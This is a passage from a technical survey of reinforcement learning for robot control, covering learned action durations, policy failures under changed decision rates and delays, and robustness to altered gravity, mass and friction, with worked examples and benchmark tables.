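This is the version for policy-gradient methods with discrete actions. Sharma and colleagues also adapted it to continuous actions, and report improvements for three algorithms, tested on 31 Atari games, five simulated control tasks and a car-racing game. A drawback is that the policy draws the duration independently of the action, so in a given state it can't make long durations more likely for one action than for another.

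Learning how long to repeat each action doesn't always beat choosing a good fixed skip. In Street Fighter II, agents that chose skips between 4 and 16 won 83% of games against the scripted Ryu. Agents that could also choose 32 won every game, as did agents with a fixed skip of 16. Nguyen and colleagues found that one such agent favoured long skips regardless of its remaining health or its distance from the opponent. In half-field football, a version of FiGAR was still far behind the fixed skip of 32 after 50,000 episodes. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues had more success with a separate program that picked one skip for each episode, gradually favoured the skips that worked, and settled on 31.

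None of these methods lets the agent stop repeating an action early. An agent can do so if it decides at every step whether to repeat its previous action. In *Select Before Act*, Nie, Fu and Gao (2025) make that decision separately for each motor, so a robot can hold its thigh steady while correcting its foot. At each step, one network chooses which motors to change, and another chooses new commands for them. They compared the method with ordinary SAC, with fixed repetition, with TempoRL, which chooses a duration in advance, and with TAAC, which decides at every step but for all motors together.

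| Task | SAC | Fixed repetition | TempoRL | TAAC | Separate for each motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,305 | 4,724 | 2,866 | 5,660 | 6,028 |
| Half Cheetah | 13,122 | 8,378 | 8,065 | 11,148 | 15,131 |
| Humanoid | 6,184 | 5,074 | 1,022 | 7,308 | 7,483 |

Fixed repetition did worse than SAC on all three tasks. In Half Cheetah, using each action twice, which lengthened the decision interval from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, cut the return by more than a third. The separate method repeated very little there, changing each motor's command every 1.2 steps on average. In Walker2d, it held commands for an average of 3.7 steps at the thigh, 2.2 at the leg and 3.4 at the foot. Its advantage over plain SAC is less certain than the averages suggest, because results varied a lot between training runs, especially in Half Cheetah.

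Deciding at every step keeps the agent responsive but doesn't save computation, because a network still has to run each time. The method also decides for each motor independently, although some groups of joints should probably hold or change together. The humanoid's 17 motors allow 131,072 combinations, and considering them all would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm samples a few during training.

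For a robot with a small onboard computer, saving computation may be the main purpose. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *TARC*, train a policy to choose an action and how long to hold it, and subtract a small cost c from the reward for each decision:

    reward for one decision = discounted rewards while holding the action − c

Policies trained in simulation ran on a radio-controlled car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with no further training. The Go1 made about 365 decisions per 1,000 control steps, which saved 64% of the computation and achieved a slightly higher return compared with a policy that decided 50 times a second. It made about 17 decisions a second while standing still, and the rate rose to 50 when someone pushed it. The car, which had to turn around and park by drifting, performed about as well as it did with a fixed 30 decisions a second, and its throttle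 commands changed 21% less in total.

To check whether flexible timing mattered, Sukhija and colleagues also trained a Go1 policy in simulation at a fixed 20 decisions a second, close to the flexible policy's average. The mean returns were similar, but the fixed policy's returns ranged from 21.5 to 31.7 across five training runs, and the flexible policy's from 29.7 to 30.6. On the car, fixed rates matched to the flexible policy's average did just as well. A variable interval therefore seems most useful when a task has both quiet periods and emergencies.

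The penalty per decision needs tuning. On the Go1, a penalty of 0.001 or less did not reduce the number of decisions, 0.005 worked well, and 0.05 or more ruined the policy. Sukhija and colleagues offer an alternative: the user sets a target number of decisions, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training to meet it.

They also applied the idea to a large model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Such models often use *action chunking*, in which they plan a sequence of different actions at once and carry out part of it before looking again. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes choosing the length of such a sequence as closely related to choosing how long to repeat an action. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the flexible version carried out 32 actions on average before planning again, while the fixed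 version always carried out 20. The flexible version had the same success rate but ran the large model about 38% less often. It also did better than a version with a fixed length of 32.

The walking robot still has to hold all its joint targets for the same length of time, and it can't interrupt a hold. The longest hold that Sukhija and colleagues allowed on the Go1 was between 0.08 and 0.2 seconds, depending on the version. If the robot is pushed just after a decision, it can therefore take that long for the policy to respond. Meanwhile, a low-level controller keeps driving the joints toward targets chosen before the push.

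## What happens when a trained policy runs at a different rate or with a delay?

A trained policy can fail when its timing changes, even if gravity, friction and the rest of the simulated world stay the same. If the decision interval is longer than in training, each action lasts longer than the policy was tuned for. With latency, each action responds to an outdated observation. In nearly all the tests below, the weights stay fixed and only the timing changes.

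### A correction held too long

Suppose a drone is meant to hover over a mark but has drifted x centimetres to the right. Its policy observes x and sets a sideways speed, which the drone keeps until the next decision. In training, the policy made a decision every 0.05 seconds and learned to send the drone back at 20·x centimetres per second. From 10 cm away, the drone flies at 200 cm/s for 0.05 seconds and stops over the mark, so no other rule would do better at that interval.

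If the same policy decides every δt seconds instead, one decision leaves an error of

    new error = x − 20·x·δt = (1 − 20·δt) · x

At an interval of 0.125 seconds, the bracket is −1.5. The drone starts 10 cm to the right of the mark, flies 25 cm to the left and ends up 15 cm past it. The next correction leaves it 22.5 cm to the right, and the one after that 33.8 cm to the left. Each correction is in the right direction but lasts too long, so the error grows by half each time.

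| Decision interval | Error after one decision | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.6·x | approaches the mark gradually |
| 0.05 s (training) | 0 | stops at the mark |
| 0.075 s | −0.5·x | overshoots, then settles |
| 0.1 s | −x | swings back and forth forever |
| 0.125 s | −1.5·x | swings further each time |

Doubling the interval is enough to keep this policy from ever settling. A policy that flew back more slowly, at 10·x, would stay stable at intervals up to 0.2 seconds, but training at 0.05 seconds does not favor it.

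The outcome also depends on what an action controls. If the policy chose a target position instead of a speed, the drone would fly there and wait, and a longer interval would only slow its reactions. If each decision moved the drone a fixed distance, deciding twice as often could make it fly twice as fast.

### Acting on an old observation

Now keep the interval at 0.05 seconds, but let each command take effect late. At the second decision the drone is still 10 cm off, because the first command hasn't arrived yet, so the policy orders the same correction again. These are the drone's positions in centimetres at successive decisions:

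    no delay:      10,  0,  0,  0, …
    50 ms delay:   10, 10,  0, −10, −10,  0, 10, 10, …
    100 ms delay:  10, 10, 10,  0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, …

With a 50-millisecond delay, the duplicate command makes the drone overshoot the target and swing back and forth indefinitely. A 100-millisecond delay makes the swings grow.

Let c be the fraction of the observed error that one command removes, and d the delay in decisions. The drone settles only if

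    c  <  2 · sin( 90° / (2d + 1) )

This limit is 2 without a delay, 1 with a delay of one decision, 0.62 with two and 0.35 with four. A policy trained with the delay can learn to make smaller corrections.

The policy could also keep its large corrections if its input included the commands that have not yet taken effect. At the second decision, the drone's policy would then receive both the 10 cm error and the pending command that will remove it, so it could avoid ordering another correction. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, give the general rule that for a delay of k decisions, the policy's input must contain the current state and the last k actions.

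*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists sensing, state estimation, running the policy, communication and the motors' response as sources of real delay. The total also varies from moment to moment. *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays* (Sandha, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements from DeepRacer, a 1/18-scale self-driving car. Its network took 15 to 20 milliseconds to run on the car's graphics processor and up to 34 on the main processor. Its camera, set to 30 images a second, delivered them 20 to 45 milliseconds apart. A simulator with one fixed interval can't reproduce this variation.

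### Training at irregular intervals

Experience at one time interval doesn't show what would happen at another. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm* that different continuous motions can produce the same transitions when sampled at fixed times. For example, a wheel that turns exactly once between observations looks the same as one standing still. An obvious remedy is to vary the interval during training.

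Nguyen did this when testing CT-SAC, the continuous-time relative of SAC. In training, the humanoid's decisions came at irregular intervals of 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, with a physics step of 0.005 seconds. Nguyen then ran the trained policies at regular intervals. On the humanoid, CT-SAC's policies had a mean return of 405, compared with 77 for SAC's. CT-SAC was already about five times as good under the irregular timing used in training, so this gap isn't evidence that its policies transfer better.

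| Task | Irregular timing, CT-SAC / SAC | Ratio | Regular timing, CT-SAC / SAC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 935 / 702 | 1.3 | 605 / 456 | 1.3 |
| Walker | 1,036 / 680 | 1.5 | 610 / 403 | 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 387 / 73 | 5.3 | 405 / 77 | 5.2 |
| Quadruped | 960 / 423 | 2.3 | 530 / 328 | 1.6 |

In three of the four tasks, the ratio hardly changed with the timing, and on the quadruped it shrank. CT-SAC's advantage therefore comes from learning better at irregular intervals, not from policies that transfer better. The return adds up a reward for each decision, and a regular episode probably contained fewer decisions, so the lower returns at regular intervals don't necessarily mean worse movement.

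All the policies in this comparison came from irregular training, so the comparison can't show whether someone who needs a policy for one regular rate would do better to train at that rate from the start.

### Giving a world model the step size

Varying the interval forces the agent to cope with timing it can't observe directly. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (Nhu, Son and Lin, 2025) makes the step size an input. Its agent trains a *world model*, a learned simulator like those described earlier. At every decision, a planner tests sequences of actions in the model, carries out the start of a good one and then plans again. If the model predicts 2.5 milliseconds ahead but the action lasts 50, the prediction covers only a twentieth of the action's duration.

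The method builds on an existing algorithm, TD-MPC2. An encoder first compresses the observation into a list of numbers, z. The networks that predict the next z, the reward and the long-term value then all receive the step size Δt, as does the network that suggests actions to the planner. The prediction has the form of an Euler step:

    next z = z + d(z, a, Δt) · (log₁₀ Δt + 5)

Here a is the action, d is a network and Δt is in seconds. The factor on the right rises only from 2.0 at 1 millisecond to 3.7 at 50 milliseconds. Multiplying by Δt itself would make the factor vary 50-fold over the same range, and training with that version failed on some tasks. Nhu and colleagues also tested a version based on the Runge–Kutta method.

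At the start of each training episode, the algorithm drew a time step between 1 and 50 milliseconds from a log-uniform distribution, which makes a step between 1 and 2 milliseconds as likely as one between 10 and 20. The main tests used nine tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a tap or closing a box. The baseline was ordinary TD-MPC2 trained at the default step of 2.5 milliseconds. For longer steps, it repeated each action, so at 50 milliseconds it carried out the same action 20 times before planning again.

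The baseline did worse at longer timesteps, and the time-aware model outperformed it across the nine tasks with the same number of training steps. In Faucet-Open, the time-aware model succeeded in about 90% of attempts at 50 milliseconds. It did not lose accuracy at the default timestep either, and reached 100% there on the Basketball task, more than the baseline trained for that timestep. These figures come from three training runs per task with ten test episodes each, so small differences are weak evidence.

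Overshoot, as in the drone example, probably explains much of the baseline's decline. Three of the four numbers in a Meta-World action control the displacement of the hand, according to the documentation of EnvPool, a library that includes the same tasks. Repeating an action 20 times can therefore move the hand much too far before the planner can correct it.

Nhu and colleagues also trained baselines at other fixed steps. On three tasks, baselines trained only at 10 milliseconds or more never succeeded at any step. They failed even at the step they were trained on, so the problem lay in training rather than in transfer to a new step. On the project page for *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, the researchers suggest that long steps skip transitions the model needs to learn from. The time-aware model does solve these tasks at long steps, perhaps because it learned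 the fast parts of the motion from its short-step episodes.

It isn't clear whether these tests changed only the decision interval or the physics step as well. Nhu and colleagues say Δt sets how often the agent observes and acts, but they don't give MuJoCo's physics step for Meta-World. EnvPool lists a frame skip of 5 for these tasks, so the default of 2.5 milliseconds could be a decision interval containing five physics steps of 0.5 milliseconds, or a single physics step within a decision interval of 12.5 milliseconds. If it is a physics step, the 1-millisecond setting must have shortened it, and the 50-millisecond setting may have lengthened it to five times the longest step that suits MuJoCo's default contacts. Some of the baseline's decline would then come from altered physics.

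The results show that one model can handle a 50-fold range of simulator settings, but they are weaker evidence about a real robot, where only the decision interval can change. A separate test on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid waves, gives clearer evidence because the simulator's step was 1 millisecond while the agent's default decision interval was 50 milliseconds. The time-aware model again outperformed the baseline.

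*RAR* (2026) later applied the idea to a model that generates interactive video and can change its time step in the middle of a sequence. The model labels each frame by the physical time elapsed instead of its position in the sequence, so short steps can capture fast motion and long steps can cover more time with the same memory.

### Giving the policy its measured delay

The world-model study doesn't include a model trained on mixed step sizes without the step-size input, so its comparisons can't separate the benefit of the input from the benefit of varied training. Sandha and colleagues made that comparison in their earlier work on Time-in-State RL, where they trained two kinds of policy under the same changing delays. The *time-aware* policies received two extra inputs, the latency and the interval between sensor readings, while the *randomized* policies did not.

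The first tests used two simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Ant, with a physics step fixed at 4.12 milliseconds. Latency ranged from 0 to 41 milliseconds and the sampling interval from 4 to 41 milliseconds, with small random changes between decisions. Policies trained without variation in timing failed under these conditions. The two kinds trained with varied timing both got worse as the delays grew, but the time-aware policies had higher mean rewards on both robots.

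A hardware test used the DeepRacer car, with policies that steered from camera images and had trained in simulation with latencies of 10 to 120 milliseconds. Each kind of policy attempted 24 laps at each latency on a real track 52 cm wide.

| Latency | Laps completed, time-aware | Laps completed, randomized |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 | 20 |
| 60 ms | 17 | 11 |
| 100 ms | 13 | 7 |

A difference of six laps out of 24 at either of the longer delays could easily be luck on its own, but together with the simulated results it is fairly good evidence that the extra inputs help when delays are long. They made no difference at 20 milliseconds.

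The inputs seem to help the time-aware policies by letting them adjust their speed to the delay. On the simulated track, these policies slowed from 1.50 to 1.40 metres per second as latency rose from 20 to 100 milliseconds, mainly in the bends. The randomized policies, which can't observe the delay and so have to choose one speed for all delays, stayed at about 1.45. At that speed, the car travels 14.5 cm before a command delayed by 100 milliseconds takes effect, more than a quarter of the real track's width.

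### Simulating the delay or predicting past it

van der Heijden, Kober and colleagues (2025), in *REX*, first estimate a robot's delays from recordings and then handle them in one of two ways. *Delay simulation* adds the delays to training. The policy then needs recent observations and actions as inputs, and it has to learn the task and the delay at the same time. *Delay compensation* lets the policy train without delays. On the real robot, a separate program works out how old the latest observation is and when the next command will arrive. It then uses a model of the robot and the commands already sent to predict the state at that moment, and passes the prediction to the policy.

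In one test, a small drone flew in circles as fast as possible. The estimated delays included 34 milliseconds between the controller and the drone's response, and 15 milliseconds in the motion-tracking cameras. In simulation, the policy trained without delays flew faster and followed the path more closely than the one trained with them. On the real drone, it oscillated around the path and became highly unstable on the smallest circle, which had a radius of half a metre. The policy trained with delays remained stable. The policy trained without delays had learned aggressive corrections that work only if they take effect immediately.

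In the other test, a policy trained without delays had to swing up a real pendulum watched by a camera. It succeeded reliably when it received the predicted state, but not when it received an ordinary estimate, which lagged by about 50 milliseconds. Prediction reduced the mean squared error in the angle from 0.069 to 0.012. The policy was also unreliable with readings from a sensor on the pendulum's axle, even though these have almost no delay, probably because the motor commands still arrived late.

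Compensating for delays makes training easier but requires an accurate model of both the robot and its delays. REX simulates delays, but they don't depend on what is happening. If a vision program takes longer when many objects are in view, for example, the simulator won't reproduce the extra delay.

A network can also learn the prediction. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026), a robot arm follows a remotely controlled leader whose signals arrive after a random delay of 90 to 290 milliseconds. A network with memory estimates the leader's motion, and the policy adds a small correction to a conventional controller. The researchers moved the network and the policy from simulation to a real arm without further training. The transfer was easier because the simulator used the manufacturer's measured dynamics and the leader's motion doesn't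 depend on the robot.

### A gait tied to the number of decisions

Weddington and colleagues trained walking policies for the Mini Pupper 2, a robot dog that costs about $300 and has motors that respond 76 milliseconds late. They trained in simulation with delays of 66 to 86 milliseconds, using either an ordinary network or an LSTM, which carries memory from one decision to the next. The ordinary network had to train in gradually harder stages to learn to walk, while the LSTM learned without them.

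The researchers then delayed the joint readings by up to another 320 milliseconds. The LSTM kept producing the same leg rhythm of 5.3 cycles a second, while the ordinary network's leg movements shrank and became irregular. This suggests that the LSTM's rhythm hardly depends on the joint readings. The test used recorded observations and the networks' commands didn't move a robot, so it doesn't show whether a robot with such a delay would stay upright. On the real robot, the researchers replaced the joint readings with predictions, so only 6 of the policy's 60 inputs, those for tilt and rotation, came from sensors. The robot still walked in every commanded direction.

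The real robot also ran at a different rate, making 25 decisions a second instead of the 50 used in training. Its legs moved at 2.8 cycles a second, about half the rate in the delay test. This would be expected if the network advances its rhythm by a fixed amount per decision, though a filter on the commands and the predicted joint readings may also have contributed. The slower rhythm was useful because the cheap motors don't follow commands well at rates above 3 cycles a second.

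### Keeping, randomizing or measuring the rate

The simplest option is to run the policy at its training rate. If the computing time varies, the robot can wait after each decision until a fixed interval has passed. Sandha and colleagues describe a drone controller that made a decision every 2 milliseconds, although its network needed only 0.8. But the interval has to be long enough for the slowest computation, so the robot must react more slowly or use a smaller network. A fixed rate also doesn't remove latency, so the training simulator still has to include the same delay.

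Randomizing the delay makes sense when it is short or hard to measure during operation. *Booster Gym* (2025) measured a humanoid's latency by commanding a small joint movement and timing the response, then trained policies with random latencies of 0 to 20 milliseconds. The policies transferred to the real robot without further training. A wide range limits a policy more, because a policy without memory must always suit the longest delay. If the drone's delay could be anything from zero to four decisions, every correction would have to stay below 35% of the error, even when there was no delay.

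Giving the policy timing information is most useful when delays are long and change during operation, as on the DeepRacer car. This requires a clock on the robot, training that covers the full range of delays, and a delay that doesn't change much between the measurement and the next action. If the delay is long but nearly constant, it may be enough to give the policy its pending actions as inputs or to use a predictor.

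Engineers often use a filter to smooth a policy's commands before they reach the motors. The filter adds further delay, which is easy to forget when matching the timing. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends putting an equivalent filter in the simulator, at the same point in the signal path and with the same sampling rate, and then checking the response of the whole system.

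## What happens when gravity, mass or friction differ from training?

Suppose a wheeled robot has to stop at a line on the floor. It approaches at 2 m/s and locks its wheels. Friction then slows it at a rate of μ·g, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, so it slides for

    distance = v² / (2·μ·g)

With its wheels locked, the robot stops in 0.25 m at a friction coefficient of 0.8 and in 0.51 m at 0.4. A policy trained on the higher-friction floor learns to lock the wheels 0.25 m before the line. On the lower-friction floor it does the same and stops about 25 cm past the line. The stopping distance doesn't depend on mass, because a heavier robot also presses harder on the floor, so the same policy would still work on a heavier robot if the brakes can lock the wheels.

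### What feedback can correct

A policy that keeps measuring its speed and its distance to the line can stop at the line on both floors if it starts braking early enough. Suppose it starts 0.6 m before the line and always brakes just hard enough to stop there, which takes a deceleration of 3.3 m/s². Friction allows up to 7.8 m/s² on the first floor and 3.9 m/s² on the second, so the policy succeeds on both without an estimate of the friction coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.3, the limit is only 2.9 m/s², and the robot overshoots by about 8 cm.

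If the reward depends on speed, training on the first floor wouldn't favour this policy, because braking late saves about 0.17 seconds. Tuning a policy closely to one floor can remove the margin it would need on another.

Feedback also stops helping when a motor reaches its limit. For example, a robot arm's policy might learn to hold up a 10 kg load by pushing with 98 newtons, plus 10 newtons for every centimetre the load sags. A 12 kg load needs 118 newtons, so it sags 2 cm and then holds. If the motor can deliver only 110 newtons, the load sinks to the floor, whatever the policy commands.

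A policy can fail under changed physics even when the motors are strong enough for the task. *RoboAda* (2026) tested a robot arm with a 35-newton payload, and separately with one joint reduced to 80% of its torque. The trained policy planned the right route both times but ran out of time, after 280 and 520 steps. A method that adapts the policy's behaviour while it runs finished the same two tasks in 167 and 217 steps, so the arm was strong enough and the unadapted policy failed because it didn't compensate for the change. These two episodes are illustrative and don't show how often such failures happen.

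Lost grip is harder to fix. Once a foot slides, pushing harder along the ground doesn't produce more force. A foot with a friction coefficient of 0.5 slides on any slope steeper than 26.6 degrees, whatever the gravity. Feedback also can't help much when the new physics require a different plan, because it mostly keeps the robot close to the plan it learned.

### A bound on the damage

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much a policy's expected return can change when the transition rule changes. For each state, take the probability of every possible next state in both worlds, and add up the absolute differences. Let ε be the largest total for any state, which can be anything from 0 to 2. If the rewards are the same in both worlds and lie between 0 and 1, then

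    change in value  ≤  γ·ε / (2·(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the policy loses at most 4.95 in value, about 5% of the highest possible value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

In the worst case, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step in the original world, but in the changed world it also has a chance of ε/2, or 0.05%, at each step of falling into a pit and earning nothing from then on. Over a horizon of about 100 steps, the chance of falling in is about 5%.

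Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original formula overestimates the damage when ε is large, because it can count the same loss more than once. An agent already in the pit can't fall in again. Their corrected formula is exact for the pit example:

    change in value  ≤  1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ·(1 − ε/2))

| Transition difference ε | Original bound | Corrected bound |
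|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83 |
| 2 | 9,900 | 99 |

Both formulas compare one policy in two worlds. A developer may also want to know how far the best policy for the training simulator falls short of the best policy for the target. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the bound, or about 9.4 points for ε = 0.001.

### Why the lemma fails for most physics simulators

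Most physics simulators are deterministic, meaning that the same state and action always lead to the same next state. If gravity changes from 9.81 to 9.82 m/s², a falling body's speed after 0.02 seconds differs by 0.0002 m/s. This makes it a different state, so each simulator assigns probability 1 to a next state that has probability 0 in the other. The probabilities differ by a total of 2, the maximum, and the corrected bound is 99 out of 100, the same as if gravity were multiplied by ten.

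Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far apart the next states are with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic simulators, it is the distance between their next states.

This measure is useful only if nearby states have similar futures, so the bound requires a smoothness assumption, called Lipschitz continuity. Let Δ be the largest distance between the two simulators' next states, L the most that the reward can change per unit of distance, and K the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. For a fixed policy,

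    change in value  ≤  γ·L·Δ / ((1 − γ)·(1 − γ·K))

If the two simulators have different values of K, the formula uses the smaller one. The formula comes from a sum that is finite only if γ·K is below 1.

Suppose the simulators differ by 1 mm per step and the reward changes by at most 1 per metre. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.9 if K is 0.9, and 9.9 if K is 1. The gap between the predicted positions also depends on K, and after n steps it is at most Δ·(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). For 50 steps, this limit is 1 cm if K is 0.9, 5 cm if K is 1, and 41 cm if K is 1.07.

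K depends on the policy as well as the physics. Two poles that lean at slightly different angles move further apart if nobody balances them. A good balancing policy brings both back upright, but a bad one can drive them apart faster. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar bound for deterministic worlds, and this bound grows as the policy's actions change more sharply from one state to the next.

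Contacts often violate the smoothness assumption. If a foot reaches a ledge by a millimetre in one simulator and misses it by a millimetre in the other, the robot stays upright only in the first. A small error in a constant can therefore do no harm for most of a walk, then cause a fall at a single step.

### Changed mass and friction in standard benchmarks

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) tested how well policies cope when mass or friction differs from training. They trained 50 policies per task with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, using the standard constants. They then changed the mass of the torso (or of the pole in a pendulum task), the friction, or both, and ran the policies without further training. Rewards fell as the constants moved away from their training values, except for a swimming robot, where changes in mass or friction had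 little effect.

They also proposed a remedy. A second agent, the *adversary*, pushes on chosen parts of the robot and earns a reward whenever the robot does badly. Training alternates between the two:

```
repeat:
    hold the adversary fixed, train the robot's policy against it
    hold the robot's policy fixed, train the adversary to disrupt it
```

Wrong physics constants can be treated as extra forces. A heavier torso resembles a downward push, and higher friction a push against the direction of motion. An adversary that applied such forces learned sensible attacks without being told how. It pushed a tilted pole further over, and it lifted a hopping robot while its foot was on the ground, which reduces grip.

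Policies trained this way performed clearly better than ordinarily trained ones under most combinations of mass and friction. They also lost little at the standard settings, where the best Walker2d policy scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training. The corresponding Hopper scores were 3,590 and 3,614. But forces can only partly reproduce the effects of wrong constants. A heavier torso, for example, is harder to speed up and slow down, and a push of limited strength can match that only for gentle movements.

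*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) introduces a benchmark that separates small changes in physics constants from large ones. Each of its six tasks has three versions. The fixed version uses default constants, the random version draws new ones near the defaults for every episode, and the extreme version draws them from further away. In Hopper, for example, friction is 0.8 in the fixed version, 0.5 to 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version. Motor power and body density vary in the same way.

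They trained policies for 15,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000. The table gives PPO's success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. "Interpolation" means training and testing on the random version. "Extrapolation" combines three tests outside the training range: training on fixed and testing on random, training on fixed and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme.

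| Task | Fixed constants | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 84 | 90 |
| Acrobot | 87 | 73 | 65 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Half Cheetah | 97 | 95 | 39 |
| Hopper | 86 | 40 | 10 |

In Half Cheetah, training across a range of constants barely reduced success within that range, but success dropped sharply outside it. Hopper, which balances on one leg, did badly even within the range. In Pendulum, PPO never learned the task with fixed constants but sometimes succeeded with varied ones, so variation can also help learning itself.

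A policy's score under changed constants can mislead because the change may make the task easier. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, many of the extreme settings combine a light car with a strong push, and the policies did better there for that reason.

Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that policies trained with fixed constants would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The table therefore doesn't show how sensitive policies are in general. The extrapolation score is also a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its three parts is zero. Comparisons between training methods are more informative. Two methods designed for changing environments mostly did worse than plain PPO and another standard algorithm. However, one of them, which trains on the worst 10% of episodes, raised PPO's interpolation score on Hopper from 40% to 81%.

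### Does a higher training score mean a less robust policy?

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested whether the policies that score best in training are also the most robust. They trained 12 policies for each setting and tested each policy in 20 episodes. On Walker2d, they varied mass, friction, gravity and a constant wind. PPO's mean return fell from 3,725 with the original constants to 3,229 with moderate changes. With changes twice as large, it was 2,462, about a third below the original. In separate tests, performance was more sensitive to mass than to wind.

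Training on varied constants didn't clearly help on this task. Those policies scored 3,418, 2,985 and 2,468 in the same three tests, which was lower than the other policies except under the largest changes, where the scores were about the same. Averaged over all five tasks, training on varied constants did improve robustness.

As PPO trained on Walker2d, its training score and robustness rose together at first, but later robustness declined while the score kept improving. Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of PPO. In four of the five tasks, variants with higher training scores tended to cope less well with changed constants, with correlations from −0.42 to −0.63. In the fifth, the double pendulum, the correlation was +0.32. With only seven variants, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance, so the evidence for any single task is weak.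 Still, the pattern is consistent with training gradually reducing safety margins, as in the braking example. Smaller networks and a reward for keeping some randomness often improved robustness, though neither worked consistently.

More recent benchmarks use larger changes and often let the learner adapt to them. In the ODRL benchmark, gravity or friction is 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its usual value. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that changing gravity takes a single edit to the simulator's file and leaves the timestep unchanged. *MOBODY* (2025) compares eight methods on such changes. In Half Cheetah, no method had a normalised score above 33 at a tenth of normal gravity, though the best scored 83 at five times normal gravity. Because these methods adapt to the changed world, their scores are little evidence of how an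 unadapted policy would do. They show that a very large change can remain difficult even with adaptation.

### Walking on the Moon

In *Do Earth-Trained Humanoid Controllers Walk on the Moon?*, Casadesus Vila, Deevi and Gao (2026) tested how changes in gravity affect a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. They trained 12 policies, some at Earth's gravity of 9.81 m/s², some at the Moon's 1.62 m/s², and some at both, with three training runs for each kind of policy. In each test, the robot stood for 2 seconds and then followed walking commands for 8 seconds. It failed if it tipped over or its pelvis dropped too low.

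On flat, hard ground, the policies trained on Earth stayed upright in 64 to 75% of lunar episodes. If falls continued at the same rate, about 7 to 18% of episodes would last a minute. The policies trained on the Moon fell in every Earth episode, nearly always within 2 seconds, so most fell before they had to take a step.

Two differences probably explain the asymmetry. First, standing on Earth takes about six times as much torque as standing on the Moon, so joint targets that hold the robot up on the Moon let its knees sag much further on Earth. Second, the robot falls faster in stronger gravity, which leaves the policy less time to react. If a body is balanced 0.78 m above its feet, the length of the G1's legs, its tilt grows about 2.7-fold every 0.28 seconds on Earth and every 0.69 seconds on the Moon. A policy making 50 decisions a second makes 14 decisions in that time on Earth and 35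 on the Moon. Since gravity and the timestep are partly interchangeable, moving the robot to Earth is similar to running the lunar simulation two and a half times as fast.

Even policies that learned to walk at Earth gravity before training further at lunar gravity fell in every Earth episode. This is a practical problem because engineers would test a lunar robot on Earth before launch.

A policy trained on rough ground and simulated soil, with gravity drawn at random between the Moon's and Earth's, stayed upright in more than 83% of episodes on Earth and 95% on the Moon in all the main tests, on slopes of up to 20 degrees. Its observations include the direction of gravity but not its strength, which it probably infers from the last ten observations, received together. Varying gravity alone wasn't enough. A version that never trained on soil fell in most tests on sand at Earth's gravity.

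### Friction on real robots

On real robots, friction matters both under the feet and inside the joints. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, tested ground friction with a four-legged Unitree Go2. They trained one policy with a ground friction of 1.0 and another with values between 0.6 and 1.0. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in 3 of 10 trials with the first policy and in none with the second. On carpet, the two policies performed about equally well. The difference on vinyl could be chance, but one would expect it there, since vinyl was the surface least like the first policy's training floor. Even with the second policy, the robot slipped when it walked backward.

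*Static friction* in a joint is the resistance a motor must overcome before the joint moves. Robot simulations often leave it out, which does little harm on many robots. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that it mattered a great deal on Saturn Lite, a six-legged robot with waterproof joints whose rubber seals cause much of the friction. Static friction in the robot's lower leg joints is 0.98% of the maximum torque, compared with 0.13% for the four-legged Unitree Go1.

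Even one percent can matter, because a policy makes many small corrections. Suppose a joint controller applies 30 newton-metres of torque per radian of error. With Saturn Lite's friction of 0.44 newton-metres, an error below 0.8 degrees produces no leg movement, so feedback can't correct it. For the Go1, this dead zone would be about 0.1 degrees.

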